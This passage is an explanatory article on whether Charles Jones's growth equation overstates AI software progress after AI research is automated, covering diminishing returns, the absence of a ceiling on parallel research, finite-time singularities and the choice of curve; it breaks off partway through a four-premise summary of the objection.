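# Does the Jones growth model overstate software progress when AI research is automated?

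## The claim, and the terms it uses

The Jones model is an equation from growth economics that links the amount of research to the speed at which technology improves. The economist Charles I. Jones wrote it to describe whole economies, and AI forecasters have since used it to estimate how fast AI software would improve if AI systems did all the research that improves it. The model allows for ideas becoming harder to find as a field advances, and it can allow for each extra researcher adding less than the one before. It sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time.

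Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill object to that omission in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for the research group Epoch AI. They argue that once AI systems can do AI research, the number of researchers could rise extremely fast. With enough researchers, the Jones model predicts practically unlimited software progress almost at once. Real research could not move that fast, because researchers have to run experiments and wait for them to finish, and because some discoveries may have to come one after another. Ho and Whitfill conclude that anyone who applies the model naively "might vastly overstate how much software progress we see" after automation.

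On this account, the model lacks a ceiling on parallel research, which is a finite limit on how fast progress can go at a given level of technology, however many researchers work at once. Diminishing returns are a weaker constraint. Under them, each additional researcher adds less than the one before, but even the billionth adds something.

Ho and Whitfill claim only that the Jones model "might" overstate software progress, and they are criticizing its use far outside the conditions it came from. In the economies Jones had in mind, the number of researchers and productivity both grow by a few percent a year, whereas automated AI research could multiply the number of researchers by orders of magnitude in a few years. They still think very fast progress is hard to rule out. The missing ceiling is one of several faults they find with the model. Another is that testing new ideas may take computing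 power on the scale of the largest training runs, which would be scarce no matter how many researchers there were. They also complain that most forecasts model AI researchers becoming more numerous, while most people picture AI becoming smarter.

The answer matters because much planning depends on how much warning the world would get. Ho and Whitfill expect that very fast software progress could concentrate economic and military power in a few companies or countries before most people knew it was happening. Most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computer hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that such measures would soon become outdated if software advanced rapidly on existing chips.

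### Software progress, its level and its growth rate

Software progress means improvement in AI algorithms, data and methods that yields more capability from the same computing power. In an example from Ho and Whitfill, a model built in 2025 might need about a third of the training compute (the total calculation that goes into making a model) that a model of equal performance needed in 2024. If software quality in 2024 counts as 1, it is then 3 in 2025. A developer can train the same model for a third of the cost, or spend as much as before and get a model as good as one that would have taken three times the computing power a year earlier.

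Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, uses "software" to mean nearly everything apart from the chips. This includes the model's structure, its training algorithm, methods for obtaining good data, the wording of prompts, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs around a model that lets it use tools or work through a long task.

The algorithmic efficiency of language models improves roughly threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4. Rates differ in other branches of AI. Forethought cites work by OpenAI in which the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard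 fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months, while for Go it halved every four months.

All these figures measure savings in compute, which are only part of software progress. When OpenAI turned its GPT-3.5 model into ChatGPT, the model became far more useful in conversation, but training compute doesn't measure that improvement. Forethought suspects that new abilities of this kind may have mattered more than efficiency. Ho and Whitfill assume that all software from a given year has the same quality, a simplification they themselves call dubious. These figures are still the best measure available, and the forecasts depend on them.

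Much confusion in this debate comes from mixing up the level of software with its growth rate. Progress accelerates only if the growth rate rises. If software quality triples every year, its level runs 1, 3, 9, 27, and the yearly steps get bigger, but progress isn't accelerating because the growth rate is constant. At double that pace, one calendar year brings two ordinary years of progress, and software improves ninefold. At ten times that pace, it brings ten ordinary years of progress, and software improves by a factor of 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000.

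When forecasters speak of AI research going ten times faster, they mean a tenfold increase in the growth rate, which has an enormous effect on the level of software. A ceiling on parallel research would also limit the growth rate, or how fast software can improve at a given moment. It would not necessarily limit how good software could eventually become.

### Full automation and the software intelligence explosion

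AI research is fully automated once AI systems can do every task involved, from choosing the question to designing the experiment, running it and interpreting the result. Forethought's test is whether the systems could replace any employee who does research and development remotely at a leading AI company.

Full automation changes where research labour comes from. Today a company has to hire people to get more researchers, and better software only makes its existing staff more productive. After full automation, better software directly increases the number of researchers. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the company can run twice as many on the same chips. Those researchers look for further improvements, which would let the company run still more.

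Automating AI research could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of chips and AI progress accelerates. Forethought holds the chips fixed to isolate the software loop, and does not expect companies to stop buying them. The assumption addresses a common doubt about runaway AI progress, because a loop that runs through software alone does not have to wait for factories, which take years to build, or chips, which take months to make.

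Full automation of AI research would probably bring a jump in the pace of progress, because the research workforce would suddenly be far larger, but it need not lead to an explosion. The pace would keep rising only if each round of improvement added researchers faster than the remaining problems got harder. Ho and Whitfill note that AI would be improving AI whether or not the pace kept rising, and that the loop could just as well die out. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one at about 60%. Omitting a ceiling could distort the estimate of the first jump, the later acceleration, or both.

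### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

A standard scenario in this debate assumes that on the day of full automation, 30 AI copies replace each human researcher, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, so a company with 1,000 researchers would have the equivalent of 900,000. The exact figures are assumptions, but the order of magnitude is not unusual. Forethought argues that shortly after full automation it would be possible to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

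The two thirties enter the product in the same way, but one is the number of copies and the other is their speed. Suppose a job consists of thirty separate problems, each needing a day of human thought. Thirty copies at human speed finish it in a day by taking one problem each, and a single copy at thirty times human speed finishes it in a day by doing them in turn. If each problem depends on the answer to the one before, the fast copy still needs one day, but the thirty ordinary copies need thirty days, because only one of them has a problem to work on at any moment.

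Extra speed therefore helps with thinking that has to happen in order, but it doesn't shorten a training run that takes a week on the available chips. A researcher who thinks thirty times faster experiences that week as a wait of seven months. Extra copies help only when the work can be divided among them. A forecaster who enters "900 times the labour" into an equation loses the distinction between speed and copies, because the result is the same for 900 copies at human speed as for one copy at 900 times human speed.

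Some forecasters treat speed separately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it "serial labor acceleration", meaning roughly that the same people work faster. The post responds to Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one Anthropic had observed. If productivity here means serial speed, that is roughly a 40-fold acceleration. The Redwood writer guesses that about fivefold would be enough. Neither number was measured directly, and the gap between them suggests how uncertain the link is between faster researchers and faster progress.

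Intelligence is a further complication, because an AI researcher might have better ideas than a human one without being faster or more numerous. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little, and they ask whether being twice as smart is worth as much as having twice as many researchers. Nobody has good data on that. One way to include intelligence in the same sum is to convert it into copy-equivalents, the number of extra copies that would help equally. This is convenient, but it assumes that enough extra copies can do what one smarter researcher can, which may be false.

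### How far automation has come

No company has fully automated AI research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that could design and develop its own successor without human help, and said "We are not there yet." But the share of the work that AI does has grown quickly.

The most detailed public figures date from September 2026, when Anthropic began publishing regular measurements of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that as of August Claude led 26% of that work and collaborated on more than 90% of it, and that none of the measured work ran fully autonomously. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from Epoch AI, at which a person gives high-level instructions and supervises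 while the AI does most of the task. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic got the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them in the most detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. The index therefore measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. A company could hand over a quarter of its tasks and gain a lot of speed or very little.

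A second body of evidence concerns how fast models are improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure as 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's analysis because, at Anthropic's request, most of the evidence its researchers found most informative was redacted from the published report, *Independent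 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal research and engineering platform at any one time in August, though people still direct them and an agent is not equivalent to a human researcher. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to the pace rising further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. However, METR measured an acceleration of about twofold, while the standard scenario starts from 900 times the labour.

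## How the Jones model turns research effort into progress

Around 1990, Paul Romer and several other economists built models in which research drives economic growth. Researchers discover ideas, and the ideas make everyone else more productive. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. In these early models, the economy's growth rate was proportional to the amount of research, so twice as many researchers would make the economy grow twice as fast. Jones (1998) points out in *Growth* that a population growing at a constant percentage rate would then make the economy's growth rate itself rise exponentially.

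Income per person in the United States grew by a steady 1.8 percent a year for 125 years, according to *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002), even though the share of American workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993. The number of American scientists and engineers in research rose more than fivefold over roughly the same period. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) concluded that the early R&D-based growth models were inconsistent with this evidence and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. In the modified version, research still produces growth, but steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth.

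Other economists instead repaired the early models by assuming that a larger population also creates a larger variety of products, so the number of researchers working on each product stays the same. Jones objected that this works only if variety rises exactly in proportion to population. If variety rises more slowly, growth accelerates again, and if it rises faster, long-run growth depends on population, as in his own model.

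Charles I. Jones of Stanford is a different person from Benjamin F. Jones of Northwestern University, who also writes about AI and research. The two wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) with the economist Philippe Aghion.

### The equation

The model comes down to one line, in which the caret marks a power:

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for a whole economy means productivity. For AI software, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute doubles A. By the paper's figures, the training compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold.

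The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. R is research input, and θ (theta) is a constant that depends on the units, so counting researchers in thousands instead of ones changes θ but not the predictions. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) determine how the model behaves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g_A:

g_A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

More research raises the growth rate. If β is positive, a higher level of technology lowers it.

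Jones's early papers use the Greek letter φ (phi) for the power of A, so that dA/dt = θ R^λ A^φ, with φ = 1 − β. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), Jones writes that he goes back and forth between the two versions, which are mathematically the same. The φ version makes it easier to see whether past discoveries help or hinder later researchers. As A rises, equally good researchers each add more to A per year if φ is above zero (β below 1) and less if φ is below zero (β above 1). Romer's model is the special case in which φ equals 1 and β equals zero, so the growth rate depends only on the amount of research.

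In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call the equation "the Jones law of motion" and write I for research input. They also point out that analysts must choose how to measure A. For example, an analyst could measure a chess program's strength by its rating or by the computing power it saves at a fixed rating, and the equation might fit only one of these measures. They recommend the scale on which exponentially growing research eventually produces exponentially growing technology.

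### Duplicated effort and harder problems

The parallel-returns exponent, λ, measures how strongly progress responds to additional research done at the same time. Suppose three laboratories spend the same month looking for a cheaper way to train a model. Two find the same trick and the third finds a different one, so three laboratories' work yields two discoveries. If one of the two had started a month later, its staff could have read about the trick and worked on something else. Jones gives this kind of duplication as the reason doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice as many distinct discoveries.

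If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling research multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 4. Jones's later work allows any positive λ, including values above 1, which would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) assume λ is below 1 and interpret it partly as a measure of how imperfectly research runs in parallel.

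The difficulty exponent, β, measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The standard example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Jones reports, from work with Nicholas Bloom and others, that this pace stayed constant for decades only because the industry kept increasing its research effort. By the end of the period, a doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

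Between 1971 and 2010, chip density doubled about 20 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If λ is 1, each doubling of density required about a fifth of a doubling in research to keep up the pace. This puts β at roughly 0.2, which means each doubling of density made the next about 15 percent harder.

For the US economy as a whole, Jones finds a β of about 3, again assuming that λ is 1. Keeping growth steady then takes eight times as much research each time productivity doubles, compared with about 1.15 times as much if β is 0.2.

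Duplication and rising difficulty both reduce the progress each researcher makes, but they have different causes. One person working alone for a century would never duplicate a colleague's work but would still face increasingly hard problems. If a million people all started on a new field at the same time, they would duplicate much of each other's work, even if the problems were easy. Neither exponent limits how fast a large enough workforce could make progress.

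### Why steady growth needs ever more research

In the growth-rate equation, rising research pushes growth up and rising technology pulls it down. Growth is steady when the two effects cancel out. If R grows at the rate g_R, then R^λ grows at λ g_R. If A grows at the rate g_A, then A^β grows at β g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = λ g_R / β

This is the model's steady state, in which technology and research input each grow at a constant rate. The economy tends to return to it. If technology grows faster than its steady-state rate, problems get harder faster than research input grows, so technology growth slows. If technology grows more slowly than that, the reverse happens and its growth speeds up.

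In the chip industry, research effort grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing that by a β of 0.2, as the formula requires, gives 35 percent, which matches the annual growth in chip density that Jones reports. This match mostly checks the arithmetic and does little to test the theory, because β was estimated from the same data.

The formula also implies that if research input stops growing, so that g_R is zero, the only steady growth rate is zero. A keeps rising as researchers make discoveries, but the same number of people face harder problems every year, so its growth rate falls towards zero. For example, suppose an economy has a λ of 1 and a β of 3, and its technology is growing by 2 percent a year when its research workforce stops growing. Technology growth then falls to 1 percent after about 17 years and to half a percent after 50.

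For most of history, the only lasting source of more research was more people. Jones explains that better education can't replace more people indefinitely. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 years of schooling make every researcher better by a fixed amount, which does not compound from one generation to the next. Moving more of the workforce into research has a similar limit, since the share cannot exceed 100 percent.

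Jones calculates that world population growth accounted for less than 20 percent of American growth between 1950 and 1993. Most of the rest came from more schooling and from a rising share of workers in research. He therefore expects growth to slow eventually, unless another source of growth replaces these. In his later review, he lists two possible sources, talented people whom the world has so far overlooked and AI that could replace human researchers.

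### The returns to research

In the steady state, the ratio of λ to β determines how much growth in technology comes from a given growth in research. This ratio is the returns to research:

r = λ/β

The parameter r is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. When research grows exponentially, its running total doubles as often as its yearly amount, so both give the same r. For chips, r is about 5, because one doubling of research came with about five doublings of density, a 32-fold improvement. For the US economy, r is about 1/3, so productivity doubles once for every three doublings of research.

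Economists can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research, but they have much more trouble estimating λ and β separately. Trammell and Korinek note that the work by Bloom and his colleagues, the source of the 1/3 figure, cannot show whether both exponents are very low or both very high. An industry where researchers duplicate one another heavily but problems barely get harder can have the same r as one where researchers rarely duplicate one another but problems get harder quickly. The separate values make little difference to a long-run forecast about an economy, because the steady state depends only on the ratio, but they matter a great deal once AI takes over the research.

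### When software does the research

Up to this point, research input R comes from outside the model. After full automation of AI research, it depends on the level of software A, because better software supplies more researchers. The simplest assumption is that R is proportional to A. Forethought makes this assumption about cognitive labour in its simulation of a software intelligence explosion.

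Replacing R with A in the growth-rate equation gives

g_A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The growth rate of software now depends on the level of software alone. Each time software doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the pace by 2^λ, while the harder problems divide it by 2^β. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger, or in other words on whether r is above or below 1.

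| λ | β | r | Effect of each doubling of software on the growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.4 | rises by 27% | growth accelerates |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | no change | growth is steady |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | falls by 19% | growth slows |

If research input doubles and r is above 1, software eventually more than doubles, which then supplies more than enough researchers to double research again. Each round is larger than the last. If r is below 1, software less than doubles, so the next increase in research is smaller and the process gradually fades.

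Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by adding up feedback loops. They measure each loop by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Growth accelerates on its own only if the elasticities add up to more than 1. Jones's original model has one loop, from the level of technology to new discoveries, with an elasticity of 1 − β. This exceeds 1 only if β is negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find, but studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found that they get harder to find. Automation adds a second loop, in which 1 percent better software provides 1 percent more researchers, who speed up discovery by λ percent. The total is then 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β.

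They allow the elasticities to vary, so in their version an acceleration can start and later stop. They also tried to measure the loop as it stood in September 2026, when people still did much of the research. On their calibration, a one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the gain per point has been roughly 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising.

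The assumption that AI researchers increase exactly in step with software may not hold, because A usually measures how efficiently a company can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently it can run one. Forethought expects the two kinds of efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates. It cites an informal analysis in which the amount of text that a model of fixed quality could process per dollar doubled about every 3.6 months from late 2021. The doubling time it cites for training efficiency is eight months, but cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain part of the difference. Ho and Whitfill allow for a mismatch by making the number of AI researchers proportional to A^c, where c is a constant. Growth then accelerates if cλ is larger than β. If doubling training efficiency supplies less than twice as many researchers, r has to be well above 1 for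 growth to accelerate.

The same loop can run through a whole economy. Trammell and Korinek consider a world where machines do the research but people are still needed to produce goods. Better technology raises output, output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. With r at 1/3, as in the estimate for the US economy, the loop is too weak to sustain growth without population growth, but it raises the long-run growth rate of technology from one third of the population growth rate to one half. With the chip industry's r of 5, and with chip research as the only input, growth would be explosive.

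### How the equation reaches infinity

If r is above 1, the equation's solution grows faster and faster until it reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

For illustration only, let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.25, and suppose software is growing at a rate of 1 a year when full automation begins. If that rate stayed constant, software would improve by a factor of 2.7 each year, a little slower than the roughly threefold improvement of recent years.

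Software first doubles in 7.4 months. The growth rate has then risen by 27 percent, so the next doubling takes 5.8 months and the one after that 4.5 months. Each doubling takes about 78 percent as long as the one before it. Because times that shrink in this way have a finite sum, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 34 months.

Calculus gives the date directly. Write k for λ − β, g₀ for the initial growth rate, and count the initial level of software as 1. The equation becomes

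dA/dt = g₀ A^(1+k)

and its solution is

A(t) = (1 − k g₀ t)^(−1/k)

The expression in brackets starts at 1 and falls steadily. It reaches zero at t = 1/(k g₀), when A becomes infinite. In the example, k is 0.35 and g₀ is 1, so this singularity arrives after 1/0.35 ≈ 2.9 years.

| Years after full automation | Growth rate per year | Level of software | Level if growth had stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
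| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 31 | 7.4 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 380 | 12 |
| 2.8 | 50 | 71,000 | 16 |

After a year, software is only about a quarter better than it would have been without the acceleration. Most of the improvement comes in the last few months. By the tenth doubling, software takes 25 days to double, and by the twentieth it takes about two days, which can be less time than an ordinary training run. The equation allows even a two-second doubling because it has no term for how long an experiment takes.

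Software will not become infinitely good, so the equation must stop being accurate by that date, and could do so much earlier.

The example also treats labour as the only input to research. Forethought's simulation includes experimental compute as a second input and holds it constant, which weakens the feedback loop.

### What determines the date

The singularity occurs only if r, the ratio of λ to β, is high enough, but its date depends on the difference between λ and β and on the initial growth rate. Halving both exponents, to 0.3 and 0.125, leaves r at 2.4 but reduces the difference to 0.175, so the singularity comes after 5.7 years instead of 2.9. Since historical data mostly reveal the ratio, a forecaster could know r exactly and still be wrong about the date by a factor of two.

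The initial growth rate matters just as much. The example started from roughly today's pace, which left out the jump in speed that full automation would probably bring. If λ is 0.6, a workforce 46 times as large makes progress ten times as fast. With an initial growth rate of 10 a year, the equation reaches infinity in three and a half months.

A jump of this size would make a big difference even if r were below 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.9, the growth rate falls as software improves. But if it starts at 10 a year, software still improves about a hundredfold in the first year, compared with a factor of 2.7 at the old pace. By the end of that year the growth rate has dropped to 2.5, still more than double its level before automation. So even someone who is sure there will be no software intelligence explosion needs to know how large the initial jump is.

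Trammell and Korinek make a similar point about research in general. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about a million billion computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Even if r is too low for lasting acceleration, they expect rapid growth for a time as computing power moves into research.

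### An equation built for whole economies

Jones designed the equation to explain how economies grow over decades, and the evidence behind it comes from gradual change. Research on chips grew 18-fold over about 40 years, one of the larger increases in the data. The standard scenario for automated AI research increases labour 900-fold on the first day. Over an 18-fold range, a power law such as R^λ can look almost the same as a curve that later flattens.

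Erdil and colleagues consider the equation appropriate when exponential growth in research should "eventually" lead to exponential growth in technology, possibly after a period of adjustment. Because this condition is about the long run, an equation can meet it and still describe a sudden change badly.

The Jones model is also harder to apply to a single company than to the world economy. Jones warns against applying it to individual countries because they use one another's ideas. Luxembourg's growth, for example, depends partly on research done elsewhere. Much of an AI company's progress today likewise rests on other people's research. If the company automated its own research and got far ahead of others, fewer of its ideas would come from outside, so its past progress would be a poor guide to its future progress.

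The exponents might also change when machines replace people. Human researchers have separate brains and exchange information slowly, whereas a company might combine its computing power into larger and better-connected systems. Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ could then be higher than it is for people. They also discuss the idea that problems get harder partly because a human mind can consider only a few ideas together. Larger AI models may not have this limitation, in which case β would be lower. Both changes would raise r. But Trammell and Korinek also point out that research may need information that only real economic activity generates, and a shortage of it could hold back even a very large number of highly capable virtual researchers.

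Jones doesn't expect the loop to take hold quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that "weak links", the tasks that still need a person, will delay the large gains. For example, a computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. If AI research is fully automated, machines have already taken over these tasks within that field, so his argument bears mainly on how soon that happens.

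On the first day of full automation, the level of software and the difficulty of the remaining problems are the same as the day before. The initial jump in the rate of progress therefore depends on λ and the size of the new workforce, not on β. λ is also the exponent that is hardest to estimate from decades of steady growth.

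## Diminishing returns without a ceiling

With the level of software, A, held fixed, as on the first day of full automation, the Jones equation reduces to

dA/dt ∝ R^λ

With λ at 0.6, the contribution of each additional researcher shrinks in proportion to R^(−0.4). When the workforce is a million times its original size, an additional researcher contributes about 1/250 as much as one did at the start. At a trillion times, it's about 1/63,000 as much.

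Shrinking contributions can add up to an unlimited total if they shrink slowly enough. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually exceeds any number. For any positive λ, the contributions of extra researchers shrink even more slowly than the terms of the second sum, so the pace of progress has no upper limit as researchers are added.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard growth models assume each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. If λ is 0.6, the first doubling speeds up progress by 52 percent, and so does the fortieth, which takes the workforce past a trillion times its original size.

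### Five minutes with infinitely many researchers

Suppose that software now doubles in a year, which is somewhat slower than its recent pace, and that λ is 0.6. The equation then gives these doubling times for larger workforces:

| Research input | Pace of progress | Time for software to double |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1 | 1 year |
| 1,000 times | 63 | 6 days |
| 1 million times | 4,000 | 2 hours |
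| 1 billion times | 250,000 | 2 minutes |
| 1 trillion times | 16 million | 2 seconds |

The difficulty exponent, β, doesn't affect these comparisons. Problems get harder over the course of a doubling, but if the workforce stays constant during that period, this increases the doubling time by the same proportion whether the workforce is large or small.

Ho and Whitfill argue that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. The equation gives absurd answers even for finite research input. With λ at 0.6, multiplying the input by about 230 million raises the pace of progress about 105,000-fold, which is enough for software to double in five minutes.

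For any improvement and any deadline, the equation gives a finite number of researchers who would be enough. A lower λ raises that number but keeps it finite. A five-minute doubling takes 105,000 times today's research input if λ is 1, and about 55 quadrillion times if λ is 0.3.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also uses Radford as an example, but for a different objection to the model. Because the model adds all research together into one quantity, it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. A ceiling on parallel research would not fix this fault, which comes from assuming that numbers can replace ability. The students could still outdo Radford as long as his pace alone was below the ceiling.

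### Infinite pace, singularities and limitless quality

The word "infinite" comes up in this debate in three senses, and an argument against one of them often leaves the others untouched.

The Radford example describes progress that becomes infinitely fast at once. This requires infinite research input at a single moment, and the equation then produces it for any positive λ, regardless of the returns to research, r. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.9, r is only 0.67, but a billion times as many researchers would still double software in about two minutes. Rejecting a software intelligence explosion because r is below 1 therefore doesn't address the missing ceiling on the pace of progress.

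A finite-time singularity comes from feedback, so it takes time to develop. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, it takes 2.9 years. If AI research labour grows in proportion to software, a singularity requires r above 1. The number of researchers is finite at every moment before the singularity.

The equation also puts no final limit on the quality of software, though real software presumably has one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several possible sources of such a limit, including the best algorithm of a given type, the best chip that silicon allows, and gaps in the training data. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect r to drop below 1 eventually for a similar reason, though they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

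Adding a limit on software quality to the Jones model would not solve the five-minute problem. If the best possible software is a million times better than today's, we can represent that limit by multiplying the right-hand side of the Jones equation by a term that falls to zero as software approaches it. With infinitely many researchers, the model would then predict that software almost reaches the limit immediately, which is finite but no more believable.

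A limit on the pace of improvement would still let software improve without end. If software could double at most ten times a year, it would improve at most about a thousandfold in one year and a millionfold in two. Ord explains that a maximum growth rate turns explosive growth into ordinary exponential growth, whereas a maximum level makes the curve flatten out.

### How much the choice of curve decides

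The Jones model uses a power law, R^λ, but other curves also give diminishing returns. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of researchers adds a fixed amount to the pace instead of multiplying it. A saturating curve flattens as it approaches a ceiling.

Past data may do little to separate them. Imagine a field whose workforce quadrupled while its pace of progress rose 2.3-fold. All four curves in this table fit those two observations:

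| Research input | Power law | Logarithm | Saturating, ceiling of about 4 | Saturating, ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 59 |
| 1 million | 4,000 | 14 | 4.0 | 800 |
| 1 trillion | 16 million | 27 | 4.0 | 1,000 |

The formulas, in order, are R^0.6, 1 + 0.94 ln R, 4.05R/(R + 3.05) and 1/(0.999R^(−0.6) + 0.001). When the workforce has doubled, their results differ by less than 10 percent, which would be hard to detect in any real record of research. When the workforce is a million times its original size, the highest result is about a thousand times the lowest.

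The logarithm has no ceiling either, but it grows so slowly that getting software to double in five minutes would take a workforce larger than today's by a factor of 1 followed by nearly 49,000 zeros. A model without a ceiling therefore doesn't necessarily predict very fast progress. The Jones model does because it uses a power law, in which each doubling of the workforce brings the same percentage gain.

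Letting λ fall as the workforce grows might make the model more realistic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how λ could fall if a rapidly growing population of AI researchers takes on the most easily divided tasks first, leaving later arrivals with work that is harder to divide. Whether this produces a ceiling depends on how fast λ falls. On the logarithmic curve in the table, a 1 percent larger workforce raises the pace by 0.94 percent at the start and by only 0.07 percent at a million times the workforce. The effective λ keeps falling towards zero, but the pace has no limit.

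Some participants in the debate already use saturating curves for another reason. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula that combines researchers with computing power, in which neither can easily replace the other. With a plausible-looking setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeds up software progress only about 30-fold. That ceiling comes from a fixed supply of computing power, not from limits on how well work runs in parallel, but the example shows how much the choice of formula can change the answer.

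The curve also determines whether feedback can lead to a singularity, in which software reaches infinity at a definite date. If AI research labour grows in proportion to software and the returns to researchers are logarithmic, the growth rate of software is proportional to (1 + 0.94 ln A) × A^(−β). Growth may accelerate for a while, but any positive power of A eventually outgrows its logarithm, so for every β above zero growth later slows and there is no singularity. If the returns followed a power law instead, the same β could allow one.

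Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, studied this sensitivity in equations that relate the speed of improvement to the current level of AI, A. If dA/dt equals A log A, the growth rate rises forever and A follows a double exponential, a curve whose exponent itself grows exponentially, but A never reaches infinity in finite time. If dA/dt equals A^1.001, A reaches infinity at a definite date, even though A log A is larger than A^1.001 at every level from about 3 to roughly 10^3960. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so the two equations differ in whether A reaches infinity only because of how they behave at levels no real system could reach.

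Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. He still counts them as limited evidence. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar warning about estimates of r from growth rates. Such an estimate works for any smooth relationship between research and progress while growth is steady, but they do not expect it to hold if self-improving AI pushes growth off its steady path.

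Existing data are far from sufficient to identify the right curve. Erdil and colleagues tried to fit the Jones equation to the record of several technologies and found that measures of research effort often did not improve the fit significantly. In those cases, a version with λ set to zero, in which the amount of research makes no difference, fit about as well. No one takes this to mean that research is useless, but if the data cannot show whether more research helps, they also cannot show how its benefits taper off at a million times the usual amount.

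### The objection in four premises

The case that the Jones model overstates progress after automation can be set out as follows:

1. At a given level of software, the model lets the pace of progress rise without limit as research input rises.
2. Real AI research has a maximum pace at a given level of software.
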